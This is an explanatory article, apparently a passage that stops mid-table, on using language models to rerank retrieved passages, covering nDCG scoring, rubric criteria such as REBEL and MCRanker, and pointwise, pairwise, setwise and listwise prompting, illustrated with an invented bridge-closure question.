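# Using language models to choose between retrieved passages, and how reliable their comparisons are

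## What it means for a model to choose between passages

In information retrieval, the field that studies search, reranking is the step between a fast first search and the use of its results. The first search has to cover millions of texts, so it uses a simple method, often little more than matching words, and returns a long list that mixes good and poor texts. A slower model then examines that list more carefully and reorders it. *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (Pandit, Mahendru and colleagues, 2025) traces the methods for this step from hand-built scoring rules, through neural networks trained on examples, to large language models. It is easy to put a question and some passages into a prompt and ask a language model which passage is better, but it is harder to know whether to trust the reply.

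### The pipeline

When someone asks a question, a first search returns a candidate pool, the set of passages a model must choose from. A passage is a paragraph or so of text from a longer document, and experimenters often use pools of 100. A judge model then compares or scores the passages. If it outputs the pool in a new order, with the best passages first, it is called a reranker. Finally, a person reads the top few passages, or another language model writes an answer from them. The second arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation.

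The answering model can process only a limited amount of text, and it usually receives only the passages the judge model selected. If the judge model drops the one passage with the answer, the answering model cannot recover it without another search.

A research agent is a language model that searches, reads the results, and searches again until it has enough for an answer. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) puts a reranker directly after each search. The agent writes a query, the search engine returns web documents, and the reranker passes a subset of them to the agent. What the agent reads affects what it searches for next, so a bad choice early on can also misdirect later searches.

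Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, measured how much reranking helps such agents, using 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of documents. An agent built on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, answered 57.2% of the questions correctly with a word-matching search alone. Adding a reranker after the search raised this to 68.9% and reduced the number of searches. An agent built on GPT-5, a much stronger model, had scored 70.1%. The reranker was monoT5-3B, which its makers trained specifically to score relevance, so the result shows how much reranking can help but is weaker evidence of how well a general-purpose model would rerank when prompted.

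### The Ashford bridge

Take the question "Why did the Ashford bridge close in 2019, and when did it reopen?" The bridge is invented, and so are the five passages in the candidate pool:

- **A** is an inspection report that gives a cracked hanger (one of the rods that hold up the deck) as the cause of the closure.
- **B** is a news brief on the closure, with no cause in it.
- **C** is a long general article on metal fatigue in bridges.
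- **D** is a newspaper retelling of A.
- **E** is a council notice with the reopening date.

Most people would probably call A the best passage, though one could argue for E. A is the original source for the cause, which is the harder half of the question. D comes close behind A because it has the same facts, but only secondhand.

Now suppose the answering model has room for two passages. If the judge model passes on the two with the most individual merit, the answering model gets A and D, which both describe the cracked hanger but don't give the reopening date. A and E together answer both halves of the question. A judge model can therefore rank every passage correctly and still select a poor set. Choosing which passages to use together is called set selection, as distinct from ranking them one by one.

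### Relevance labels and nDCG@10

Researchers usually check whether a judge model chose well by comparing its choices with relevance labels, which are grades people gave passages for how well they answer the question. A collection's labels are called qrels.

The most widely used labels come from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations at the US standards institute NIST. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track*, give the scale for passages:

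| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3, perfectly relevant | The passage is dedicated to the question and contains the exact answer |
| 2, highly relevant | It has some answer, but an unclear one, or one buried in other material |
| 1, related | It seems to be on the subject but does not answer |
| 0, irrelevant | It has nothing to do with the question |

Labels like these take a lot of work. For that year's 53 passage questions, NIST's assessors graded more than 10,000 passages and gave only 1,086 of them a 3.

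The usual way to turn labels into a score for a ranking is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places. Each passage contributes a gain, normally its label, and the gain counts for less the further down the passage stands. For a list cut off at place k,

DCG@k = sum over places r = 1 to k of (gain at place r) / log₂(r + 1)

The divisor is 1 at the first place, about 1.58 at the second and 2 at the third. nDCG is a list's DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible order, and it runs from 0 to 1.

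Suppose an assessor looks only at why the Ashford bridge closed, and gives A a 3, B a 1, and C, which never mentions Ashford, a 0. A reranker returns them in the order A, C, B, so the gains are 3, 0, 1:

- DCG = 3/1 + 0/1.58 + 1/2 = 3.5
- Ideal order (3, 1, 0): 3/1 + 1/1.58 + 0/2 ≈ 3.63
- nDCG ≈ 3.5 / 3.63 ≈ 0.96

Putting C above B costs very little. Had the reranker returned C, B, A, with the one useful passage at the bottom, the score would be about 0.59. (Some software uses 2 to the power of the label, minus 1, as the gain, which rewards top-grade passages more heavily. The order A, C, B then scores 0.98.)

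Reranking with a language model can improve search results, but a weak enough model can make them worse. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for reranking pools of 100 passages for 97 TREC questions. The first search, a standard word-matching method called BM25, had an nDCG@10 of 0.493. When a model with 27 billion parameters chose among the same passages, the score rose to about 0.73. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored between 0.161 and 0.545 depending on the procedure, and four of the seven procedures produced a worse ranking than BM25.

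nDCG also doesn't measure how well passages complement one another. For the full two-part Ashford question, A, D and E would each plausibly get a 2 on the TREC scale, since each has part of the answer. A ranking that starts with A and D would then have the same perfect nDCG over its first two places as one that starts with A and E. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* that real systems have the same problem: five passages can have a perfect nDCG@5 and still repeat one another, conflict, or lack a key fact.

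Unlabelled passages are another problem. Benchmarks normally give them a gain of 0, so an excellent passage that no assessor ever read counts as worthless. And the labels are coarse. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, ran 14 rerankers on 649 questions from a set of small benchmarks called NanoBEIR. On 45.6% of the questions nDCG@10 could hardly tell the rerankers apart: either all of them scored 1, or all scored 0, or at least half of the pairs tied. (The work comes from Cohere, which sells rerankers and so has an interest in finer measures.)

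### Selecting evidence and grading systems

In the pipeline, the judge model is part of a search system and picks evidence for an answer. People also use judge models to find out which of several search systems is better. The judge model supplies the labels for that comparison because human labels cost too much.

Choosing between passages and judging whether each one is relevant are the same act. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, quote Soboroff's earlier argument that both are "essentially predictions of relevance." They tested the idea by having eight rerankers produce relevance labels. In roughly 40–50% of the comparisons, the rerankers did as well as or better than UMBRELA, a tool built for that task, which has OpenAI's GPT-4o grade passages on the TREC scale.

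But an error has different effects in the two cases. Say the judge model prefers B to A. If it is selecting evidence, the user gets an answer that lacks the cause of the closure. If it is grading systems, a system that found B gets credit that belongs to one that found A, and a team may adopt the worse system. Random grading errors partly cancel out over hundreds of questions, but a consistent bias doesn't, because it pushes every judgment in the same direction.

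Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, give the clearest demonstration that a model's success at selecting passages does not carry over to evaluating the results. They took the top 60 sets of search results from a 2024 TREC track and reranked each with UMBRELA's grades. The results improved according to human labels, but UMBRELA became less reliable for evaluating them. Its labels gave twelve of the reranked systems an nDCG above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, while human labels put the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better for about 8% of pairs before the reranking and 18% afterwards.

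The overlap can be less obvious. When Meng, Mo and colleagues had their rerankers grade one another, each tended to give the highest scores to itself and others in its model family. For example, the judge made from RankLLaMA-7B ranked RankLLaMA-7B first and the larger RankLLaMA-13B second, while the judge made from RankLLaMA-13B reversed the two. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) leaves open whether model judges can reliably distinguish two strong systems when the difference is small but real, even if the judge is unrelated to either system.

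### Why compare at all

People seem to find it easier to decide which of two passages is better than to grade each one, which requires a consistent idea of what separates a 2 from a 3. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, note that human assessors compare faster and more consistently than they grade, and that comparison picks up differences that grades miss. In one TREC collection, 55 passages shared the top grade for a question about which foods are high in iron. One of them lists about nine kinds of food, from red meat to beans. Another covers only broccolini and mentions iron among other nutrients. Either can pass for a full answer on its own, but the first is plainly better when the two are side by side.

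In the experiments of *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), people decided slightly faster when they had to pick a winner, but each judgement took longer in total because they had to read two texts instead of one.

Comparing passages can also avoid a problem with language models' grades, which may be too high. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) reports that UMBRELA gave its top grade to 3,063 passages over three years of TREC data, while human assessors gave theirs to 2,429. If a model overrates every passage equally, its comparisons are still correct.

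However, a comparison doesn't measure how good either passage is on its own. A judge model shown only B and C will pick one, although neither answers any part of the Ashford question. Schmidt and colleagues point out that comparisons separate close candidates for one question but provide no common scale for ranking the winners for different questions, and that absolute grades provide that scale but leave many passages tied.

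A comparison is also useful only if the verdict depends on what the passages say. If A beats D when A comes first in the prompt, A should still beat D when it comes second. D shouldn't win just because a journalist writes smoother prose than a bridge inspector. Adding C to the prompt also shouldn't change which of A and D wins. Schmidt and colleagues arrange their prompts so that middling passages mostly don't appear next to outstanding ones, because the contrast would lower the middling passages' scores.

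Models judge passages in four main ways. In a pointwise judgement, the model scores one passage on its own. In a pairwise judgement, it chooses between two passages shown together. In a setwise judgement, it picks the best passage from a small group, and in a listwise judgement, it orders or scores many passages in one prompt. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Rerankers with Synthetic Data and LLM-Based Supervision* (2025) presents these as different trade-offs between cost and accuracy, but the best choice also depends on the purpose. Arabzadeh and Clarke compared several kinds of model judgement on the same TREC questions. According to the summary of their results in *TRUE* (2025), pairwise choices came closest to human labels, while yes/no and graded labels ranked whole search systems more accurately.

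## Writing the criteria for a good passage

A judge model needs a definition of "better", whichever way it compares passages. If the prompt contains only the question, two passages and "which is better?", the model has to supply its own standard. It could choose A because it is the original source, D because it is easier to read, or C because it is long (models tend to favour long and polished text). It may also use a different standard on the next pair. Written criteria help if two people could apply them to the same passage and mostly agree.

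### Relevance, depth, specificity and coherence

A passage is relevant if it contains something a person would use to answer the question. Sharing a subject with the question, as B does, isn't enough. Depth is how much a passage explains beyond the bare fact. Specificity is whether a passage deals with the particular case in the question or with such cases in general. Coherence is whether a passage's sentences fit together and make sense without the rest of the document.

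These definitions are still loose. It helps to turn each one into a question that someone could answer from the passage alone:

| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does it state why the bridge closed, or when it reopened? | A, D and E pass; B and C fail |
| Depth | Does it explain how the damage led to the closure? | A passes, and D probably does; B, C and E fail |
| Specificity | Does it give facts about this bridge in particular? | A, B, D and E pass; C fails |
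| Coherence | Can a reader follow it without the rest of the document? | All five pass, if the cuts between passages fall in sensible places |

Wording matters most in the criterion for depth. C is the most detailed passage, but its detail is about metal fatigue. A criterion that only mentions "thorough detail" would still rank it first. E fails the depth test, but that doesn't make it a worse passage, because a date needs no explanation.

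*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) splits relevance into four criteria. Exactness is how precisely the passage answers the question. Topicality is whether the passage is about the whole subject of the question and not just one word of it. Coverage is how much of the passage deals with the question, and contextual fit is whether the passage gives useful background. A model grades each criterion from 0 to 3 in a separate prompt, and a final prompt turns the four grades into one label on the TREC scale. B would do well on topicality and badly on exactness, and a single relevance score would not show that difference.

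One of their examples is the question of whether larger lobsters become tougher when cooked. Two passages were graded, and neither answers the question. Both got 1 for exactness and 2 for topicality. The first, mostly about how overcooking makes the tail tough, got 2 for coverage and 2 for contextual fit. The second, a chef's remarks on the texture of different parts, got 1 for each of those criteria. The final labels were 2 for the first passage and 1 for the second, the same as the human labels.

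### Authority, recency and diversity of viewpoint

Authority is how well placed the source is to know the fact. Passage A has authority on the cause of the closure, because the inspectors examined the hanger, and E has it on the reopening date, because the council announced it. D only repeats what the inspectors found. The text alone often doesn't show whether an inspector or a blogger wrote it, so the judge model's prompt should also include the publisher and date.

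Recency is easy to misapply, because a newer passage isn't always better. It matters when a later event could have made the older passage wrong. A report from 2019 is still good evidence for why a bridge closed in 2019. E is more likely to be out of date, because councils postpone reopenings and a later notice could give another date.

Diversity of viewpoint only really makes sense for several passages. A single article can describe several views, but the reader needs to find them somewhere in the evidence set, not in every passage. It also matters only if people disagree about the answer. Nobody needs an opposing view on the cracked hanger. (A and D don't count as two independent sources for it either.)

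A judge model can score relevance, depth, specificity, authority and recency one passage at a time, but it needs the whole set to score diversity, repetition, and whether the evidence answers both halves of the question. Coherence can be scored for a single passage or for a set.

Fact-checking researchers have had people grade evidence at the level of the set. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, gave graders a scale from 1 to 5 for each criterion and described every point on it. For coverage, graders compared the evidence that a system had retrieved with reference evidence that people had already collected for the claim. (This is a different thing from Farzi and Dietz's coverage, which is one more reason to define the word in the prompt.)

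| Score | Coverage | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None of the reference evidence | Not coherent |
| 2 | Very little of it | Mostly incoherent, with disconnected sentences |
| 3 | About half | About half of it is coherent |
| 4 | Most of it | Almost all of it makes sense as a whole |
| 5 | All of it | One unified and logical text |

Relevance and repetition had similar scales, and a 5 for repetition meant there was none. A and D together would get about 3 for coverage and a low score for repetition, while A and E would do well on both.

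Even with these descriptions, people disagreed. Thirteen teams from a fact-checking competition graded 30 examples each. Akhtar and colleagues kept a team's work only if it had graded five check examples correctly, which left 278 annotations. They measured disagreement by standard deviation, which was 0.8 to 1.3 points depending on the criterion. That is a lot on a five-point scale.

A live search system has no reference evidence to compare with, but one of the methods in *Ev2R* doesn't need any. A model splits the claim into separate facts and counts how many of them the evidence supports or contradicts. For the Ashford question, the equivalent would be to check for two items, the cause and the date. With GPT-4o, these counts had a correlation of 0.24 with people's ratings of coverage, 0.20 with their ratings of coherence and roughly zero with their ratings of repetition. The correlation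 with coverage is disappointingly low. The result for repetition is expected, because counting facts doesn't measure it, so the criteria should include a separate question about repetition if it matters.

### REBEL

REBEL ("RErank BEyond reLevance") is probably the best-known attempt to put several criteria into one reranking prompt. In *Relevance Isn't All You Need*, LeVine and Varjavand (2025) argue that reranking only for relevance can make the final answers worse, and that adding other criteria fixes this.

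REBEL's simpler version uses one fixed prompt for every question. The judge model sees all the candidate passages at once and gives each a relevance score from 0 to 10. It discards any passage below 3. It then scores the rest from 0 to 5 on depth, diversity of perspectives, clarity and specificity (one criterion), authority, and recency. The prompt describes the top and bottom of each scale. For diversity, for instance, a 5 engages with a variety of perspectives or sources and a 0 is entirely one-sided. The model sorts the passages by

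final score = relevance + 0.5 × (depth + diversity + clarity + authority + recency)

and settles ties by authority.

In the second version, the model writes criteria for each question, and the process takes two calls. In the first call, the model is given the question but not the passages. It chooses which qualities matter, defines and weights them, and writes a complete reranking prompt. In the second call, the model applies that prompt to the passages. The instructions for the first call include five sample questions with finished rubrics. For a question about the latest treatments for chronic back pain, the sample criteria are recency, authority and specificity. For one about tax policy and inequality, they are diversity of perspectives, authority and the number of countries compared.

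LeVine and Varjavand tested both versions on 107 questions about AI research papers. GPT-4 had helped to write the questions, and people had checked them. The answers were in 13 papers, and another 410 papers served as distraction. GPT-4o reranked the passages and wrote the answers, GPT-4 graded the results, and each method ran ten times. There were two measures:

- Retrieval precision is the share of the selected passages that GPT-4 considered relevant.
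- Answer similarity is GPT-4's rating, from 0 to 5, of how closely the answer matched a reference answer.

Compared with no reranking, rerankers that used relevance alone, including a commercial one from Cohere, raised retrieval precision but lowered answer similarity. The fixed REBEL prompt raised both. The two-call version raised both further, but took longer. The paper plots these results with 95% confidence intervals but doesn't give the numbers in the text.

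The result is interesting, but it's weak evidence for these five criteria in particular. LeVine and Varjavand presented the work as a poster at an ICLR 2025 workshop. They used one collection, in which nearly every document is a technical paper, so the criteria were unlikely to do harm by favouring an impressive source on the wrong subject. They didn't tune the weight of 0.5. To isolate the effect of the other criteria, they ran a two-call version with relevance as its only criterion, but they also left out the sample rubrics, so that comparison changes two things at once.

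### How the general article wins

Suppose a judge model applies the fixed prompt to A and C and gives these scores:

| | Relevance | Depth | Diversity | Clarity | Authority | Recency | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, inspection report | 8 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 8 + 0.5 × 15 = 15.5 |
| C, article on metal fatigue | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 + 0.5 × 24 = 16 |

C wins, although it doesn't mention the bridge. None of the individual scores is absurd, since A does give one point of view and is several years old.

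The five secondary criteria can add up to 12.5 points, against 10 for relevance. A passage with a relevance of 3, just enough to clear the floor, and full marks on everything else gets 15.5, as much as A. To match it, a passage with a relevance of 10 needs 11 of the 25 raw secondary points. In the instructions for the two-call version, LeVine and Varjavand explain that strong secondary scores should let a passage overtake one with "slightly higher relevance", but the formula allows it to overtake one whose relevance is seven points higher.

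Two criteria irrelevant to the question, diversity and recency, cause most of the problem in this example. Without them, A and C both have 14 secondary points, and A wins 15 to 11. This is the best argument for choosing criteria separately for each question. The sample rubrics for REBEL's two-call version mostly have three secondary criteria, which together can add at most 7.5 points.

### Keeping relevance in charge

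The simplest remedy is to lower the weight, w. A beats C if 8 + 15w is more than 4 + 24w, so w must be below 4/9, or about 0.44. At 0.4, A scores 14 and C scores 13.6. But that only fixes this pair, and another pair would need a different weight.

A more thorough remedy is to use the secondary criteria only to break ties. With whole-number relevance scores and 25 secondary points, any weight below 1/25 = 0.04 guarantees that the secondary points never overturn a difference in relevance. But small errors in relevance can then decide the order. If the model happens to give D a 9 and A an 8, D ranks first despite A's authority. A coarser relevance scale reduces this problem. On the four-grade TREC scale, A and D would probably get the same grade, and authority would then put A first.

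Another option is to raise the relevance floor from 3 to 5, which removes C before the secondary scores count. But a judge model might give E a 5 because it answers only half of the question, and a floor of 6 would then remove the only passage with the reopening date. The floor should therefore apply to a passage's score on the part of the question it answers best, not to its score on the whole question.

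The effect of a floor also depends on how strict the model is. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian exam-practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The models agreed about equally well with human scores (correlations of 0.47 to 0.56), but the strictest averaged 219 points below the most lenient. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with the human graders but failed with one strict model. Correcting that model's average with 100 human-graded essays cut this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that the human graders had failed. Relevance scores may behave differently from essay scores, but a proportionally similar shift would move a score out of ten by more than a point. Whoever sets a floor should check it against some human-labelled passages,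 and again after changing the model.

Models can also be too generous. In Farzi and Dietz's experiment, 1,009 of 4,412 labels were at least two grades away from the human label, and 92.2% of those were too high. Many of these high labels seem to have been given to passages like B, which are on the subject but leave out the detail that the question is about.

Yes/no questions leave less room for this. For the Ashford pool they could be:

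1. Does the passage state why the bridge closed in 2019?
2. Does it state when the bridge reopened?
3. Does it come from someone with direct knowledge of that fact?

A passage is kept only if the answer to the first or second question is yes, and the third question only ranks the passages that are kept. C is excluded however well written it is, and A ranks above D. Some evidence suggests that models apply such criteria more consistently than vaguer ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports relatively high agreement between judge models on criteria with an explicit signal in the text, such as whether a reply contains a refusal, and particularly weak agreement on vaguer criteria such as cultural sensitivity.

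But a model can be strict or lenient about yes/no questions too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models classify 600 answers as accurate or not. A more detailed prompt reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, while accuracy rarely changed much. A single yes/no question also produces many ties, so a rubric needs several. Schmidt and colleagues use five.

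### Criteria that a model writes for each question

MCRanker, an earlier system described in *Generating Diverse Criteria On-the-Fly to Improve Pointwise LLM Rankers* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024), writes new criteria for each question. GPT-4 reads the question and invents two people who might ask it, such as a health professional and a concerned citizen for a question about the best masks against COVID-19. A third role, a specialist in text analysis, is the same for every question. In each role, GPT-4 writes a list of criteria with percentage weights, then uses the list to score each passage from 0 to 10. MCRanker ranks the passages by the sum of their three scores.

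One test question was how the effects of COVID-19 on African Americans differed from those on the rest of the US population. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 gave 9 out of 10 to a passage on the social and psychological effects in African-American communities. Human assessors had labelled the passage not relevant, presumably because it contains little about the difference. In MCRanker, 35% of the weight in the public health researcher's criteria was for African-American experiences and 25% was for comparison with other groups. The three roles gave the passage 4, 4 and 6, a total of 14 out of 30.

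Over eight datasets, with 100 passages per question from a word-matching search, MCRanker had an average nDCG@10 of 0.514. GPT-4 with a plain prompt had 0.478. Guo and colleagues then took the system apart on two of the datasets, one about COVID-19 and one, Touché, made up of debate questions:

| Method | COVID-19 | Touché |
|---|---|---|
| One score, no criteria | 0.793 | 0.252 |
| One score, with criteria | 0.799 | 0.305 |
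| Three roles, no criteria | 0.800 | 0.262 |
| Three roles, one set of criteria for the dataset | 0.823 | 0.278 |
| Three roles, criteria for each question | 0.842 | 0.325 |

On Touché, the criteria accounted for most of the improvement. On the COVID-19 questions, neither the criteria nor the roles did much alone, but together they added about five points (0.05). Writing the criteria once for the whole dataset, instead of for every question, gave 60% of the full gain on COVID-19 and about a third on Touché.

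GPT-3.5, a weaker model, also got substantially better results when it applied criteria written by GPT-4. When it did every step itself, it did only about as well as with a plain prompt. These models are long out of date, but having a stronger model write the criteria and a weaker one apply them would still save money, because writing criteria takes a few calls per question and applying them takes several per passage.

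There is some reason to doubt the percentage weights. GPT-4 returned one number per role without showing a score for each criterion, so readers can't tell whether the comparison criterion counted for 25%. In another published example, the question is about a type of blood-pressure drug, but one criterion is access to health care in African-American communities, and the weights add up to 120%. This may be a copying error in the paper, since the same criterion appears in the example above. But a model could make the same kind of mistake, and a program can at least check that the weights add up to 100%.

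### Separate scores or one impression

A list of criteria is useful only if the model scores each criterion independently. Psychologists have long known that human graders are prone to the halo effect, in which a general impression affects every individual score. In the Ashford pool, C's scholarship might lead a model to give C a higher score for specificity as well.

Sunkavalli tested for this with the essays, each of which got five sub-scores. Some correlation between sub-scores is legitimate because good writers tend to do well on everything, so the test measured the correlation that remained after a statistical model accounted for the essay's quality and the judge's strictness. When six cheaper models gave all five scores in one call, the median remaining correlation was 0.31. When they gave each score in a separate call, it fell to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. Trained human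 graders also show a halo effect, and a comparison on the same essays found no credible evidence that the models' was worse. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion per call in its main runs, citing the halo effect, but doesn't recommend either practice outright.

Separate prompts don't guarantee that the criteria measure different things. Farzi and Dietz used one prompt per criterion, and 69% of passages still got only high grades or only low ones. Some of this overlap is expected, because a passage on the wrong subject can't be exact either. But when they used the grades to rank search systems, removing a criterion usually made little difference, and one criterion was sometimes enough. On TREC's 2020 questions, the ranking based on Llama-3-8B's grades had a correlation of 0.984 with the human ranking using exactness alone, and 0.972 using all four criteria.

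A judge model's overall verdicts may also have little to do with its scores on the individual criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to check this by fitting a regression that predicts the verdicts from the scores. R², the share of the variation in the verdicts that the regression could explain from the scores, was 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini and only 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

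REBEL's fixed prompt makes this hard to check because the model scores every passage on every criterion in one call, does the arithmetic itself, and prints only the final scores. Having the model return each score and applying the floor and weights in ordinary code would be safer. Anyone could then see that C won on diversity and recency. Scoring each criterion in its own call would separate the judgments more fully, but scoring 100 passages on relevance and five secondary criteria would take 600 calls per question. Farzi and Dietz's method, with four criteria and a final label, took more than five times as long as UMBRELA's single prompt on the same Llama-3-8B model.

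## Choosing how the passages are compared

The same criteria can go into four kinds of prompt, listed below in roughly the order researchers tried them. Each later kind was partly a response to problems with the earlier ones. To keep the sample prompts short, they contain only the question of which passage helps most. Real prompts would also include the criteria.

### Pointwise judgement

A pointwise prompt shows the model a single passage:

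> Question: Why did the Ashford bridge close in 2019, and when did it reopen?
> Passage: [text of A]
> Does the passage answer any part of the question? Reply Yes or No.

The model returns one word. A, D and E should all get a Yes, so the result is a three-way tie. A common way to break such ties is to look at the probability behind the word. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they compute a score for every possible next token before choosing one. *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual formula for turning the scores of the two possible replies into a relevance score:

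relevance = exp(s_yes) / (exp(s_yes) + exp(s_no))

If the scores for Yes and No are 2 and 0, the relevance is 0.88. If they are 3 and 0, it is 0.95.

Sorting by these numbers works only if they are calibrated, meaning that 0.9 stands for the same degree of relevance for every passage. Often they are not. A short council notice and a long inspection report might get different scores just because the model is more confident about short texts. The model sees only one passage at a time, so it can't correct a score by comparing the passage with the others. Some commercial models return text without probabilities, so the ties remain unless the prompt asks for a finer grade.

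Pointwise judgement is still useful. The calls don't depend on one another, so 100 can run at the same time, and each passage gets its own score, which is needed to apply a relevance floor.

### Listwise judgement

A listwise prompt includes many passages and asks for an order:

> Rank these five passages by how well they answer the question "Why did the Ashford bridge close in 2019, and when did it reopen?" Reply with the numbers only, best first, in the form [2] > [1].
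> [1] [text of A] … [5] [text of E]

A good reply would be "[1] > [5] > [4] > [2] > [3]", which puts A first, then E, D, B and C. The model can use everything in the prompt, so it could detect that D repeats A. The method also needs no relevance scores and works with models that return only text.

*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced the best-known version, RankGPT. The models of the time couldn't take 100 passages in one prompt, so RankGPT used a sliding window of 20. It first ranked passages 81 to 100, then 71 to 90, and so on until it reached 1 to 20. Each window overlapped the next by ten places, so the best ten passages in each window were ranked again in the next. A passage that started in 100th place could therefore reach the top in one pass. The passages left behind were only partly sorted, but this matters little if only the first ten places count.

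The model has to write out a complete and valid order, and it doesn't always do so. Over 97 TREC questions, GPT-3.5 left out 153 passages, listed 14 twice, and refused to rank seven times. GPT-4 left out only one passage but refused 11 times, with replies such as "None of the provided passages is directly relevant to the query". That may well have been true of a window near the bottom of the pool, but a program can't turn it into a ranking. RankGPT put missing passages at the end in their original order, so if the model left out E in the Ashford pool, the only passage with the reopening date would end up last. A program should at least check that every identifier appears exactly once, and ask again if not.

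Ranking 100 passages with GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per question at 2023 prices. When GPT-3.5 ranked all 100 and GPT-4 reranked only the top 30, the cost dropped to about $0.14, while nDCG@10 on the 2019 TREC questions fell only from 0.756 to 0.736.

RankGPT's rankings also worked well as training data. GPT-3.5's rankings for 10,000 questions cost about $40, and a model with 435 million parameters trained on them averaged 0.530 on eight other benchmarks, compared with 0.494 for GPT-3.5 itself. *ResRank* (2026) reports that RankVicuna and RankZephyr later used a similar method to transfer GPT-4's ranking ability to open models with 7 billion parameters.

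### Pairwise judgement

Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, tried RankGPT's prompt on FLAN-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters. Very few of the replies were usable. The model would name a single passage, list the identifiers in numerical order, or write something that a program couldn't parse. The researchers, who worked at Google, concluded that ranking a list was too hard for such models and gave them an easier task:

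> Question: Why did the Ashford bridge close in 2019, and when did it reopen?
> First passage: [text of A]
> Second passage: [text of D]
> Which passage answers the question better? Reply First or Second.

The model returns one word, or the probabilities of the two possible words. In the method Qin and colleagues call Pairwise Ranking Prompting, the model compares every pair twice, with the passages swapped the second time, because their order can affect its choice. If it chooses the same passage both times, that passage wins. Otherwise the pair counts as a tie.

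The results below are nDCG@10 for reranking the same pools of 100 passages. The monoT5-3B reranker is there for comparison.

| Method | Model | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching only | BM25 | 0.506 | 0.480 |
| Trained reranker | monoT5-3B | 0.718 | 0.689 |
| Pointwise, Yes or No | FLAN-UL2 | 0.646 | 0.654 |
| Pairwise, every pair | FLAN-UL2 | 0.724 | 0.707 |
| Listwise | GPT-3.5 | 0.658 | 0.629 |
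| Listwise | GPT-4 | 0.756 | 0.706 |

Switching FLAN-UL2 from pointwise to pairwise judgement added five to eight points, bringing this fairly small model level with GPT-4 on only one of the two sets of questions. This is good evidence that comparison helps a weak model. It doesn't show that pairwise judgement beats listwise judgement with a strong model, because FLAN-UL2 couldn't do the listwise task and nobody ran GPT-4 on the pairs.

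Pairwise judgement has two main weaknesses. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of passages, and the model has to choose between two passages even if the reader needs both. A and E each answer half of the Ashford question, so "which is better?" doesn't have a very meaningful answer.

*Leveraging Reference Documents* reduces the number of calls by comparing every passage with the same reference passage. With B as the reference, the Ashford pool would need four calls. But A, D and E would probably all beat B easily, and their order would depend on small differences in probability, much as in pointwise judgement.

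### Setwise judgement

Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*, proposed this form as a compromise between pairwise and listwise judgement:

> Which of these passages best answers the question "Why did the Ashford bridge close in 2019, and when did it reopen?" Reply with one number.
> [1] [text of B]
> [2] [text of C]
> [3] [text of E]

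The reply should be 3, for E. One call has then done the work of two pairwise comparisons, E against B and E against C, and the model had no long list to get wrong. A sorting procedure combines many such choices into a ranking. (The term isn't entirely settled. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) uses "setwise" for prompts that return all the relevant passages in a group.)

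If the model writes only the winning label, E, that doesn't show whether B beats C or whether E won easily. *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026) describes a version that uses the probability of each label instead of having the model write one. Setwise ranking picks the passage with the most probable label, but the same probabilities could also be used to rank the other passages.

Comparing passages in larger groups takes fewer calls, but quality falls if the groups are too large. Li and colleagues had three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters find the top ten of 100 passages. Increasing the group size from three to 20 reduced the number of comparisons from about 452 to 49, and nDCG@10 hardly changed (0.690 and 0.689). With groups of 50 or 100, quality fell sharply.

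Models can also fill a ranking from the bottom by repeatedly naming the worst passage left in the whole pool. In a test of nine models, this gave an average nDCG@10 of 0.568, against 0.645 for naming the best. Naming both in each call gave 0.627 and needed half as many calls for a complete ranking. Models seem to be better at finding the best passage than the worst, perhaps because a pool usually contains many passages that are about equally useless.

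### What 100 passages cost

With 100 passages there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, which makes 9,900 calls if the model sees each pair in both orders. An efficient sorting procedure needs roughly 100 × log₂(100) ≈ 660 comparisons, because it doesn't ask about pairs whose order it can infer. A window of 20 that moves by ten places takes (100 − 20) / 10 + 1 = 9 calls. (*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* gives the figure as ten.)

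The last column of the table counts how many passages the model has to read, including repeats:

| Method | Calls | Passages read |
|---|---|---|
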